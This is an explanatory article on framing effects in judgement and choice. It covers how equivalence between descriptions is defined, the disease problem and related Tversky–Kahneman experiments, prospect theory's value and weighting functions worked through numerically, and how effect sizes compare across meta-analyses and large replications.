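# Framing effects: how wording changes judgement of the same claim

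## What a frame is, and when two descriptions say the same thing

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts, called frames, lead people to different judgements or choices. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the subject famous in 1981 with a choice between two programmes against a disease, and researchers have since reported framing effects in medicine, shopping, opinion polls and political campaigns. These effects matter in practice because anyone who writes a leaflet or a survey question has to choose some wording. They also raise a philosophical problem, because a person whose opinion of a treatment changes with the phrasing appears to be responding to something other than the treatment, which standard theories of rational choice do not allow.

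The simplest cases involve a single number. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reprints a scenario about a rare disease that doctors have treated the same way for 20 years and a new experimental treatment for it. Some participants read that 85% of patients who undergo the new treatment survive at least five years, while others read that 15% die within five years. Those who read the survival figure typically rate the treatment more highly.

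If 85 patients in 100 are alive after five years, 15 are dead, so judging the treatment differently under the two wordings looks like a mistake. But the scenario doesn't say how many patients survive on the old treatment, so readers have to guess whether 85% is good. McKenzie and colleagues argue that speakers tend to mention survival when survival is high compared with the usual treatment, and deaths when deaths are high. If they are right, a reader who grows warier at "15% die" may be making a sensible guess that fewer patients died on the old treatment. Whether the two groups of readers really disagreed depends on what it takes for two descriptions to say the same thing.

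### Description invariance

Description invariance, which some economists call extensionality, is the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgement or choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) give the standard statement in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference".

They defend invariance by comparing it with the other principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which a person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Cancellation is the principle that a person should ignore any circumstance in which all the options have the same outcome, and many theorists have given it up. They think transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) is open to question. Dominance, the principle that a person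 should choose an option that is better in some circumstance and no worse in any other, seems essential to them. They put invariance in the same class as dominance, and add that it is so basic that theorists rarely state it. A theory that represents a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities leaves out how the gamble was worded, so it treats all wordings alike even if nobody decided that it should.

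Philosophers and psychologists still argue over whether a rational person must obey invariance. The answer depends on what counts as "the same choice problem", and Tversky and Kahneman give two definitions in a single paragraph. Two descriptions are of the same problem under the first definition if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them that way, and under the second if they differ only in form and the actual outcomes do not change. The definitions can give different results, because somebody might agree that the outcomes are identical and still think, on reflection, that the two problems are different.

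### Four tests of sameness

Under the loosest standard in use, two descriptions are equivalent if their final outcomes are the same. Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to imagine themselves $300 richer and then choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another 128 people imagined themselves $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. With the starting money included, both groups faced the same choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $500 or $300. In the first group, 72% took the sure option, compared with 36% in the second.

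Tversky and Kahneman call these two problems essentially identical, and the final amounts of money are the same in both. But the statements in them are not logically equivalent. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is, and "you gain $100" can be true of someone who never loses any money. A person who thinks it worse to have $500 and give some back than to have $300 and receive more has not misread the problems. At most, they care about something that a theory of final wealth leaves out.

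The treatment scenario is a better example of equivalence. Every patient either survives at least five years or dies sooner, and the two percentages add up to 100, so neither sentence can be true without the other. Sher and McKenzie observe in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that researchers often leave "equivalent" undefined, and usually mean logical equivalence when they do define it. Logical equivalence is an appealing standard because people seldom disagree about whether it holds.

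Two descriptions can be logically equivalent as written but mean different things to readers. In the disease problem, 600 people are at risk, and one programme is described as either "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die". These are equivalent if the numbers are exact, but the psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people naturally read the first as "at least 200". If they do, and they also read the second as "at least 400", then the first allows for all 600 people living and the second for all 600 dying. The only result compatible with both is exactly 200 survivors. It is disputed whether people actually read the descriptions this way, and Fisher (2020) notes in *Meaning and framing* that other psychologists have failed to confirm Mandel's results.

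Equivalence is harder to establish in opinion polls. In the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, counts such results as framing effects if the two questions can be shown to be equivalent. The gap in the answers doesn't show whether they are. Respondents may have taken "forbid" to mean something stronger, such as a law with penalties, or they may have understood both wordings the same way and disliked the sound of one. To find out, an experimenter has to ask people what they took the words to mean, separately from asking what they would choose.

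The linguist Bart Geurts proposed a more demanding standard, under which two phrases mean the same thing if either can replace the other inside a longer sentence without changing what that sentence means. The pair from the disease problem fails this test. Adding "it's good that" to the version about people saved produces an unremarkable sentence, but adding it to the version about deaths produces a monstrous one. "85% survive" and "15% die" would also fail, as would probably any other pair in which one wording mentions the good outcome and the other the bad. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this kind of difference matters to rationality unless the two phrases also give the listener different information. For judging experiments, it seems more useful to ask whether readers of both versions understand the stated facts the same way.

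People who understand two descriptions to state the same fact may still learn different things from them. Fisher describes an experiment by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson in which participants read about Mary, who leaves a glass on her kitchen table and returns to find that its contents have changed. When Mary called the glass "half full", 50% of participants thought it had been full before, compared with 80% when she called it "half empty". Both groups could have understood that the glass was now filled to the midpoint and still drawn different conclusions about what it had held earlier, because people are more inclined to call a glass half empty if it used to be full.

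This pair is not information equivalent, a term Sher and McKenzie introduced in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Two descriptions are information equivalent if a listener can draw the same relevant inferences from either, including inferences about the speaker. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" and "boys are just as good as girls at math" are not information equivalent either. Both assert equality, but the first treats boys as the standard for girls to match, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues point out in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (2026).

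This last test is strict because being told a fact is different from simply knowing it. Knowing that 85% survive supports the same conclusions as knowing that 15% die. But a patient knows that a doctor *said* "85% survive", and Sher and McKenzie argue that this is a different fact from the doctor's having said "15% die", even though the two statements are logically equivalent. The treatment scenario could still pass the test if, for instance, the patient knew that the doctor had tossed a coin to choose the wording. Experimenters do roughly that when they assign people to frames at random, but participants see only one ordinary-looking paragraph and usually have no way of knowing it.

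### Kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing experiments by what the researcher rewords and what the participant is asked to do. They thought results looked mixed because researchers were using the word "framing" for several different procedures.

In their first type, risky-choice framing, the experimenter rewords the outcomes of a choice between a sure option and a risky one, and measures how willing people are to take the risk. The usual example is the disease problem, in which one group reads that one programme saves 200 people for certain and the other is a gamble on saving all 600. A second group reads the same outcomes described as deaths.

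In attribute framing, the experimenter describes one property of a thing with either of two complementary figures and asks people to rate the thing, with no gamble involved. Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, had consumers rate ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers rated the beef more favourably under the lean label, but the difference was smaller once they had tasted it. Levin and Gaeth explain this by averaging, in which tasting the beef gives people good evidence about it and so dilutes the label's effect. The example of the treatment with 85% survivors is also attribute framing.

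Goal framing concerns persuasion. Both versions of a message recommend the same act, but one describes the benefit of doing it and the other the disadvantage of not doing it. In a 1987 experiment by Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken, which Druckman summarises, some women learned that examining their breasts increases the chance of finding a treatable tumour, and others learned that not examining them decreases that chance. Women in the second group were more likely to do the examinations. Goal framing has featured less in the debate about rationality than the other two types.

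Researchers who use these procedures generally try to hold the facts fixed. Much of what political scientists and media scholars call framing does not try to do this, and Druckman distinguishes the two kinds. Equivalence framing uses different but logically equivalent words, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing stresses different considerations about an issue. For example, people tended to support more government spending on the poor when Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault presented it as giving poor people a better chance to get ahead, but tended to oppose it when they presented it as leading to higher taxes.

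Here the two messages differ in content. One is about the prospects of the poor and the other is about tax bills, and either could be true while the other was false. A voter who hears only the first has a reason for the policy that a voter who hears only the second lacks. Description invariance therefore does not apply, and the difference in their opinions is no evidence that either voter has violated it. The case is harder if a voter already knew both facts, because the message may only draw attention to one of them. But the messages still make different claims, so comparing responses to them does not test whether people treat equivalent descriptions alike.

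Some effects are hard to classify as either equivalence or emphasis framing. In one survey, only 36% of Americans agreed that the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, but 73% agreed when they were first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The question about Communist reporters was worded identically in both cases, so this looks like a clear case of equivalence framing, but Druckman prefers to treat the two questions as one block. Asking about American reporters first makes people think of even-handedness, which they might not otherwise have considered, so the result is closer to emphasis framing.

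Scholars add to the confusion by using the word "frame" in two ways. Some mean the words and images in a speaker's message, while others, including Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, mean the chooser's own conception of the problem. Druckman calls these frames in communication and frames in thought. In his sense, a framing effect occurs when a frame in communication, the only kind that experimenters control, shapes a frame in thought.

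Researchers study emphasis framing much more often than equivalence framing. In *Conceptual Issues in Framing Theory* (2011), Porismita Borah reviewed roughly 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007 and found that about 60% used emphasis framing and about 20% used equivalence framing. Much of the research behind the general claim that "framing changes people's opinions" therefore compares people who received messages with different content. The claim may well be true, but this research tells us little about how wording affects opinions when the facts stay the same.

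### How experimenters measure the difference

In a between-subjects experiment, each person sees only one frame. The experimenter assigns people to frames at random, so that with enough participants the groups should be alike in other respects, and then compares the groups' answers. Most early framing experiments used this design. It gives a clean estimate of how much the wording changes a group's answers, but no individual has been inconsistent, because each person answered only one version.

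A within-subjects experiment gives each person both frames. In one reported by McKenzie and colleagues, people rated ground beef once as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", and 45% of them gave two different ratings. A between-subjects experiment could not have shown how many individuals changed their rating. But people who see both frames may notice that they are equivalent. Of the 55% who gave the same rating twice, some were presumably unaffected by the label, and others may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) gave 102 participants both frames for all three types of framing in two sessions a week apart, which should make the first answers harder to remember.

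For choices, the simplest measure of a framing effect is the difference in percentages. In the money problem, the difference between 72% and 36% is 36 percentage points. Ratings are harder to compare because one point means something different on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point scale. Researchers therefore often report an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average.

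Holmes and colleagues report figures that can be used to calculate *d*, although they compared two groups of readers, not two frames. They tested how well people pick up the unstated implications of sentences like the one about girls and boys. People who had gone along with such an implication when judging who was better at maths averaged 0.80 on the test, and those who had not averaged 0.70. The standard deviations were 0.27 and 0.31, or about 0.285 when combined, so *d* = (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.285, which is about 0.35. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the higher group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if *d* were zero. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

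## Tversky and Kahneman's experiments and the prospect-theory explanation

### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave short questionnaires to students in classrooms at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read descriptions that gave the number of people saved (a gain frame), while another 155 read descriptions that gave the number who would die (a loss frame).

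| | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Loss frame | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will (78%) |

Both rows describe the same pair of programmes. Saving exactly 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Each programme also saves 200 people on average. Yet most people preferred the certain result in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

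Dislike of risk cannot explain both majorities. Suppose, as in expected utility theory, that a person values no survivors at 0 and 600 survivors at 1. The gamble is then worth 1/3, so they should take the sure option if they value 200 survivors at more than 1/3, and gamble if they value them at less. The possible numbers of survivors are the same in both frames, so their choice should be too. If the two groups of students were alike, about the same share of each should have taken the sure option.

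Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, but gave no figures for them. Barbara McNeil and colleagues compared physicians with other people in a 1982 experiment on lung cancer treatment, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1986. Some participants read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and that all 100 radiation patients live through treatment. Others read that 10 of the surgery patients die and none of the radiation patients do. The researchers reworded the one-year and five-year results in the same way. Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The difference was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

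### Prospect theory step by step

Tversky and Kahneman explained these reversals with prospect theory, their 1979 account of choice under risk. They meant it to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. According to the theory, a person first forms a picture of the options, including what counts as a gain or a loss. The person then values each option as pictured and chooses the one with the higher value.

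People value outcomes relative to a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral. Better outcomes count as gains and worse ones as losses. Kahneman and Tversky explained in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) that in the gain frame of the disease problem, the reference point is the disease killing all 600 people, so every survivor is a gain. In the loss frame, it is nobody dying of the disease, so every death is a loss.

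Reference points can also shift without a change in wording. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a gambler who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. The bet could bring a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 relative to the money the gambler has now, but relative to the start of the day, it could bring the gambler back to even or deepen the loss to $150. According to prospect theory, people who count from the start of the day should be more willing to bet, and long shots are indeed most popular in the last race.

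A value function then turns gains and losses into subjective value. Its main property is diminishing sensitivity, meaning a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. Daniel Bernoulli proposed something similar in 1738, but he applied it to a person's total wealth, which gives no reason to treat gains and losses differently.

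Diminishing sensitivity has opposite effects on the two sides of the reference point. When people count lives saved, the first 200 add more value than the next 200, so saving 200 for certain looks good compared with a gamble on saving 600. When they count deaths, the last 200 seem less bad than the first 200. Four hundred certain deaths therefore seem nearly as bad as 600, and a chance of avoiding all of them looks worth taking. The graph of the value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, flattening in both directions to form an S shape.

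The function is also steeper for losses than for gains. Kahneman and Tversky call this loss aversion, and it explains why people turn down fair bets. In one sample, most undergraduates refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30.

The last ingredient is the decision weight, which takes the place of probability. An impossible event has a weight of 0 and a certain event a weight of 1. In between, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little. As a result, a rise from 95% to 100% has more effect on a choice than a rise from 30% to 35%. If a gamble yields a gain *x* with probability *p* and a loss *y* with probability *q*, and otherwise changes nothing, its overall value is

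V = π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y)

where v is the value function and π gives the decision weights. In expected utility theory, π(p) would simply be *p*, and v would apply to the final outcome, however a person arrived at it.

The 1979 and 1981 papers described the general shape of these curves. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on them. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each, at a flat fee of $25. A computer showed gambles for hypothetical money, such as a 25% chance of winning $150 and a 75% chance of winning $50, and the students compared each gamble with a series of sure amounts. These formulas fitted the median student:

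v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 bends the curve, because any exponent below 1 gives diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, since it makes a loss count for a little over twice as much as an equal gain.

### The disease problem in numbers

These figures describe choices about money, and nobody knows whether the same exponent fits human lives. They still show how the explanation works. The simplest version uses the stated probabilities without decision weights. The reference point is saving nobody in the gain frame and nobody dying in the loss frame, so both outcomes have a value of zero. Each gamble therefore has only one other outcome to value.

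| | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Loss frame | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418 |

The sure option has the higher value in the gain frame (106, against 93 for the gamble), but the gamble has the higher value in the loss frame (−418, against −439 for the sure option). Most of the students chose the higher-valued option in each frame.

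The curvature of the value function produces this reversal, and any exponent between 0 and 1 would produce it too. With an exponent of 1, the sure option and the gamble would tie in both frames. Loss aversion doesn't explain the reversal, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss frame and so cancels. Without it, the values would be about −195 for the sure option and −186 for the gamble, so the gamble would still have the higher value. Loss aversion matters when an option mixes possible gains with possible losses, as the coin toss does.

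Decision weights change the sizes of these differences. The 1992 paper gives the formula

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A probability of 1/3 of a gain then has a weight of 0.336, almost exactly what it would have had anyway, and the gamble in the gain frame is worth 94 instead of 93. But a probability of 2/3 of a loss has a weight of only 0.564, which raises the gamble in the loss frame from −418 to −353. Weights therefore add a good deal to the appeal of gambling with deaths. They could not produce the reversal alone, because with an exponent of 1 they would make the gamble slightly better in the gain frame as well, by 202 to 200.

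The same formulas imply that the reversal depends on the odds. Suppose the sure option saved 30 people and the gamble had a 5% chance of saving all 600. People give a 5% chance of a gain far more weight than 5%, and the gamble would have the higher value in both frames, at 37 against 20 in the gain frame and −532 against −599 in the loss frame. The students in the 1992 experiment did change their attitude to risk with the odds. When the probability of the larger outcome was at least 50%, they made risk-averse choices 88% of the time for gains and risk-seeking choices 87% of the time for losses. When it was 10% or less, they made risk-seeking choices 78% of the time for gains and risk-averse choices 80% of the time for losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. In the loss frame of the disease problem, the larger outcome is 600 deaths, and its probability of 2/3 falls in the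 higher range. In the gain frame it is 600 people saved, and its probability of 1/3 lies between the two ranges.

Prospect theory correctly predicts the direction of the original result for a wide range of curves, which counts in its favour. It does not predict the size, because nothing in the formulas converts a difference of 13 units of value into a choice made by 72% of a class. Kahneman and Tversky remarked that risk seeking in the loss frame was stronger than risk aversion in the gain frame, as the decision weights would suggest. But the figures were 78% and 72%, and in groups of about 150 a gap of six points could easily be chance.

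The larger difficulty is the reference point. The calculation assumes that people who read "200 people will be saved" take 600 deaths as their reference point, and that people who read "400 people will die" take no deaths as theirs. Somebody who read about 200 survivors and thought of the other 400 would have no particular reason to count the outcome as a gain. Tversky and Kahneman had no independent measure of the reference points their students used, and they conceded in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available". Prospect theory predicts how people will choose once they have a reference point, but Tversky and Kahneman described only informally why the wording should determine that point.

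Other researchers have confirmed much of what prospect theory implies about risk. Kai Ruggeri led a replication of the 1979 experiments in many countries. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reported that all the original results held up in Australia and Hong Kong, and 77% of them in Bulgaria and Chile, where the samples were smallest. These results support the theory's curves more than its assumption about how wording sets the reference point.

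### Rewording the chances

The 1981 paper contains several other pairs of problems, some of which keep the content closer to identical than others. The strictest pair rewords the chances of winning but keeps every outcome and probability the same.

Some of Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing builds on the certainty effect, which has nothing to do with wording. Cutting a probability by a given factor matters more when the outcome was certain to begin with. Tversky and Kahneman asked 77 people to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% took the sure $30. They asked another 81 people to choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30 option. The chances of winning in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first, and in expected utility theory, dividing both chances by the same number should not change anybody's preference.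 The French economist Maurice Allais had discovered the effect in 1953.

Prospect theory explains the switch through decision weights. A person will take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45 if v(30)/v(45) is greater than π(0.80), and will take a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30 if the same ratio is less than π(0.20)/π(0.25). With the 1992 figures, v(30)/v(45) is about 0.70, π(0.80) is about 0.61, and π(0.20)/π(0.25) is about 0.90. Both conditions hold, so the person switches. If the weights equalled the probabilities, both thresholds would be 0.80, and the ratio could not be above the first and below the second.

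The certainty effect involves different gambles, so it does not violate description invariance. To produce a framing effect, Tversky and Kahneman presented the choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45 as a two-stage game. In the first stage, players had a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Those who reached it would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Since 25% of 80% is 20%, the options were still a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Yet 74% of the 85 people who read this version chose the $30, compared with 42% of those who read the one-stage version.

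The 74% is close to the 78% who chose the $30 when it was certain. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people ignore the opening stage, because it is the same whatever they choose, and treat the $30 as a sure thing. They called this the pseudocertainty effect. The experiment is in some ways better evidence than the disease problem, because the outcomes and probabilities are all stated and participants knew that one in ten of them would play for real money, with the experimenters drawing a ball from a bag in front of them.

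Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether regret could explain why people choose differently in the two-stage and one-stage games. A player who reaches the final stage, gambles and loses knows that the other choice would have paid $30, while a player who loses the one-stage game cannot be sure of that. The order of events could therefore give people a reason, beyond the wording, to choose differently. Tversky and Kahneman redesigned the games so that players would always learn what the other choice would have brought, and reported in 1986 that the certainty and pseudocertainty effects were as strong as before.

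They also gave all three problems to the same 205 people, without payment. About 76% chose the same prize in the two-stage game as in the choice with the sure $30, but only 49% chose the same prize in the two-stage game as in its one-stage equivalent. Of the other 51%, 83 people took the $30 in the two-stage game and the $45 in the one-stage game, while 21 did the reverse. Carelessness alone should have produced about equal numbers of each.

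Physicians showed the same pattern with treatments for tumours. At a meeting of the California Medical Association, Tversky and Kahneman asked 72 of them to choose between a moderate treatment, which gave an expected 18 years of life if it worked, and a radical one, which gave an expected 30 years but carried a greater risk of imminent death. In one version, the moderate treatment had a 25% chance of working and the radical one a 20% chance, and 32% chose the moderate treatment. In another version, there was a 25% chance that the tumour was treatable. If it was, the moderate treatment was certain to work and the radical one had an 80% chance. Each treatment's overall chance of working was the same in both versions, but 68% chose the moderate treatment in the second.

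The 1986 paper describes a pair of lotteries in which framing led people to make a clearer mistake. The colour of a marble drawn from a box would determine what participants won or lost. One lottery was at least as good as the other for every colour and better for some, and when the colours were laid out side by side, all 88 participants chose it. The experimenters then merged colours that had the same payoff within a lottery, which left every payoff and probability unchanged. The worse lottery now had two winning colours and one losing colour, while the better lottery had one winning colour and two losing ones. Of 124 participants, 58% chose the worse lottery, even though one in ten of them would play for real money.

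Some economists had complained that the 1979 version of prospect theory allowed people to prefer an option that was worse in every respect. The 1992 version uses weights that rule this out, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the theory can therefore no longer explain choices like those of the 58%.

### Two decisions at once

Another 150 people in the 1981 experiments made two decisions at the same time. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. As prospect theory predicts, most people took the sure gain (84%) and gambled on the loss (87%), and 73% did both.

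Together, those two choices give a 25% chance of finishing $240 up and a 75% chance of finishing $760 down. The opposite choices, gambling on the gain and accepting the sure loss, give a 25% chance of finishing $250 up and a 75% chance of finishing $750 down. That is $10 better either way, but only 3% of people chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations, already added up, all 86 picked the better one.

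This is a looser test of wording than the two-stage game, because the combined version does some arithmetic for the reader and offers two combinations where the original offered four. But the result does not depend on comparing groups. Everyone who chose the worse combination had one available on the same page that was $10 better in every outcome, so they violated dominance. Assuming they preferred more money, this was a mistake even if the two versions are not equivalent.

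The result also held with real payments, at least small ones. Tversky and Kahneman divided all the amounts by 50, making the sure gain $4.80, and told 126 new participants that one in ten of them would play. They added a third decision with only positive outcomes so that nobody would lose money overall. Sixty percent of participants chose the worse combination, and 6% chose the better one.

### Calculators and theatre tickets

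Two further problems from 1981 are about shopping, and they differ in their facts as well as their wording. In the first, people imagined buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15, and learned that another branch of the shop, 20 minutes' drive away, was selling the calculator for $10. 68% said they would make the trip. In the second, given to other people, the jacket cost $15 and the calculator $125, and the other branch was selling the calculator for $120. Only 29% said they would go.

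The total bill is $140 in both cases, and the trip saves $5. Tversky and Kahneman think that people compare the saving with the price of the calculator and ignore the jacket. Because of diminishing sensitivity, a drop from $15 to $10 should then feel larger than a drop from $125 to $120, by about 30% on the 1992 curve. They cite shop prices as a sign that people also behave this way outside the classroom. John Pratt, David Wise and Richard Zeckhauser had found that when one product costs twice as much as another, its price varies about 1.86 times as much between shops. If shoppers worked equally hard to save every dollar, the spread should be about the same for cheap and expensive goods.

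Still, the two versions describe different purchases. The calculator costs $15 in one and $125 in the other, and a shopper might reasonably think that a third off is a bargain worth having. The problem shows that people care about something other than the $5 and the 20 minutes, but not that they judge the same situation differently when it is worded differently.

In the theatre problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 note. They asked 200 others to imagine that they had already bought the ticket and lost it. In the first group, 88% said they would pay $10 to see the play, compared with 46% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people do a form of mental bookkeeping, in which they add the lost ticket to the cost of the play, bringing it to $20, but do not assign the lost note to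 any particular expense.

In both cases the person is $10 poorer and can see the play for another $10. But losing a ticket and losing a banknote are different events, so the two versions differ in more than wording. Kahneman and Tversky conceded in 1984 that the versions of the ticket and calculator problems might "differ also in substance", because paying twice for one ticket may be more annoying than losing cash. They added that people who give weight to such feelings need not be violating invariance.

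Tversky and Kahneman had some evidence that people would rather ignore the difference between losing a ticket and losing cash. When they gave both versions to the same people, those who answered the lost-cash version first were more willing to replace the lost ticket. Answering the lost-ticket version first did not make people less willing to buy a ticket after losing cash. Seeing both versions apparently persuaded some people that a lost ticket is equivalent to lost money. The comparison is therefore a useful way to think about one's spending, but it is weak evidence of a framing effect in the strict sense.

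### What the design leaves open

Nobody's life depended on the answers to the disease problem. The money problems suggest that payment makes little difference, and in 1992 Tversky and Kahneman cited an experiment by Colin Camerer with several hundred people. Those who would actually play their gambles chose much like those who would not. But the prizes in such experiments are usually small, and the finding may not carry over to decisions about public health. Stephen Eraker and Harold Sox came a little closer to such decisions by asking several hundred clinic patients to make hypothetical choices between drug treatments for headaches, high blood pressure and chest pain. Most patients avoided risk when the outcomes were improvements and took risks when they were deteriorations. Patients who had these conditions chose no differently from those who didn't.

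Each student also read only one frame. If the two groups were alike, the gap between 72% and 22% means that at least 50% of people would change their choice with the wording. The figure could be as high as 94% if many people also switched the other way. The 1981 results cannot narrow this range or show what happens when somebody sees both versions. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that the reversal persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes, but they published no percentages for it.

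Kahneman and Tversky asked 132 undergraduates two questions, separated by a short unrelated problem. One was whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $95 and a 90% chance of losing $5. The other was whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100. The two offers are financially identical. More than half of the students answered consistently, but 55 contradicted themselves within minutes, and 42 of those 55 rejected the gamble but accepted the ticket. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people mind a loss more than they mind a cost.

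The disease problem also states only part of the sure option's outcome. A student who read that 200 people would be saved had to work out what would happen to the other 400. Later experimenters set out to fill this gap in the wording.

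## How large the effect is in replications and meta-analyses

Researchers have given the disease problem to well over 100,000 people since 1981. The gap between the two frames has replicated, but it is usually about half as large as in Tversky and Kahneman's original classroom studies.

Choices, unlike ratings, have no average score to compare, so researchers often calculate *d* from the odds. In the original disease problem, the odds of choosing the sure option were 72 to 28 in the gain frame and 22 to 78 in the loss frame, a ratio of about nine. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 0.55 gives about 1.2, which is on roughly the same scale as *d*. A *d* of 0.60 means that the odds are about three times as high in the gain frame as in the loss frame, for example when 63% choose the sure option in the gain frame and 37% choose it in the loss frame.

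### Pooling the published experiments

In 1998, the psychologist Anton Kühberger published the first comprehensive meta-analysis of framing, which combined more than 200 effects from over 100 studies with about 30,000 participants into one estimate. The average *d*, weighted by sample size, was 0.31. Some studies copied the disease problem closely, while others used quite different tasks.

*The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference* (Kühberger et al., 1999) covered only problems modelled on the disease problem. Across more than 40 studies, 63% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame. This gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study, converts to a *d* of about 0.49.

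Published experiments can exaggerate an effect because journals tend to accept statistically significant results, and many of the others never appear. A result is usually called significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if wording made no difference, is below 0.05. *A meta-analytic re-appraisal of the framing effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) corrected the 1998 estimate with a method called p-curve, which uses only the significant results. Their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no effect, but bunch near zero if there is one. The amount of bunching indicates how large the effect is.

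Steiger and Kühberger's correction for publication bias raised the estimated framing effect from *d* = 0.31 to 0.52, although such corrections normally lower estimates. They concluded that framing effects are "highly reliable and robust". However, the method they used, p-curve, estimates the average effect in experiments with statistically significant results, and when tasks differ, those experiments tend to use the most effective ones. In framing research, *d* ranges from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on how the experimenters set up the problem. The 0.52 is therefore probably a fair estimate for tasks that work well, but too high as an average of all the tasks researchers have tried.

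### Large replications

A more direct way to avoid publication bias is to report every result. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) did this for 13 psychological effects in *Investigating variation in replicability*, the report of the Many Labs project. They gave the same short computer session to 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 in the United States and 11 elsewhere. Their version of the disease problem named the participant's own country and dropped the word "Asian", which Tversky and Kahneman had used to describe the disease. The framing effect had a *d* of 0.60.

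Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently. They included two of the polling results discussed earlier: the difference between "forbid" and "allow", and the effect of asking about American reporters abroad before asking about foreign reporters at home. The reporter questions used North Korea in place of the Communist countries. The other three effects replicated poorly, including the claim that a glimpse of the American flag makes people more conservative, so the project was able to detect weak findings.

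The largest replication came from COVIDiSTRESS, an online survey that ran from March to May 2020. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a *d* of 0.69 from the answers of 88,181 people in 47 countries. Im and Chen used the answers of over 100,000 people from 49 countries in the same survey and reported a Cohen's *h* of 0.61. Although *d* and *h* measure the difference between two percentages in different ways, the two results describe nearly the same gap.

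| Analysis | Effect size | Gap in points, if choices centre on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis | *d* = 0.31 | 14 |
| Steiger and Kühberger, the 1998 data corrected | *d* = 0.52 | 23 |
| Steiger and Kühberger, experiments published in 2016 | *d* = 0.56 | 25 |
| Klein and colleagues, Many Labs | *d* = 0.60 | 27 |
| Im and Chen, COVIDiSTRESS | *h* = 0.61 | 30 |
| Rachev and colleagues, COVIDiSTRESS | *d* = 0.69 | 30 |

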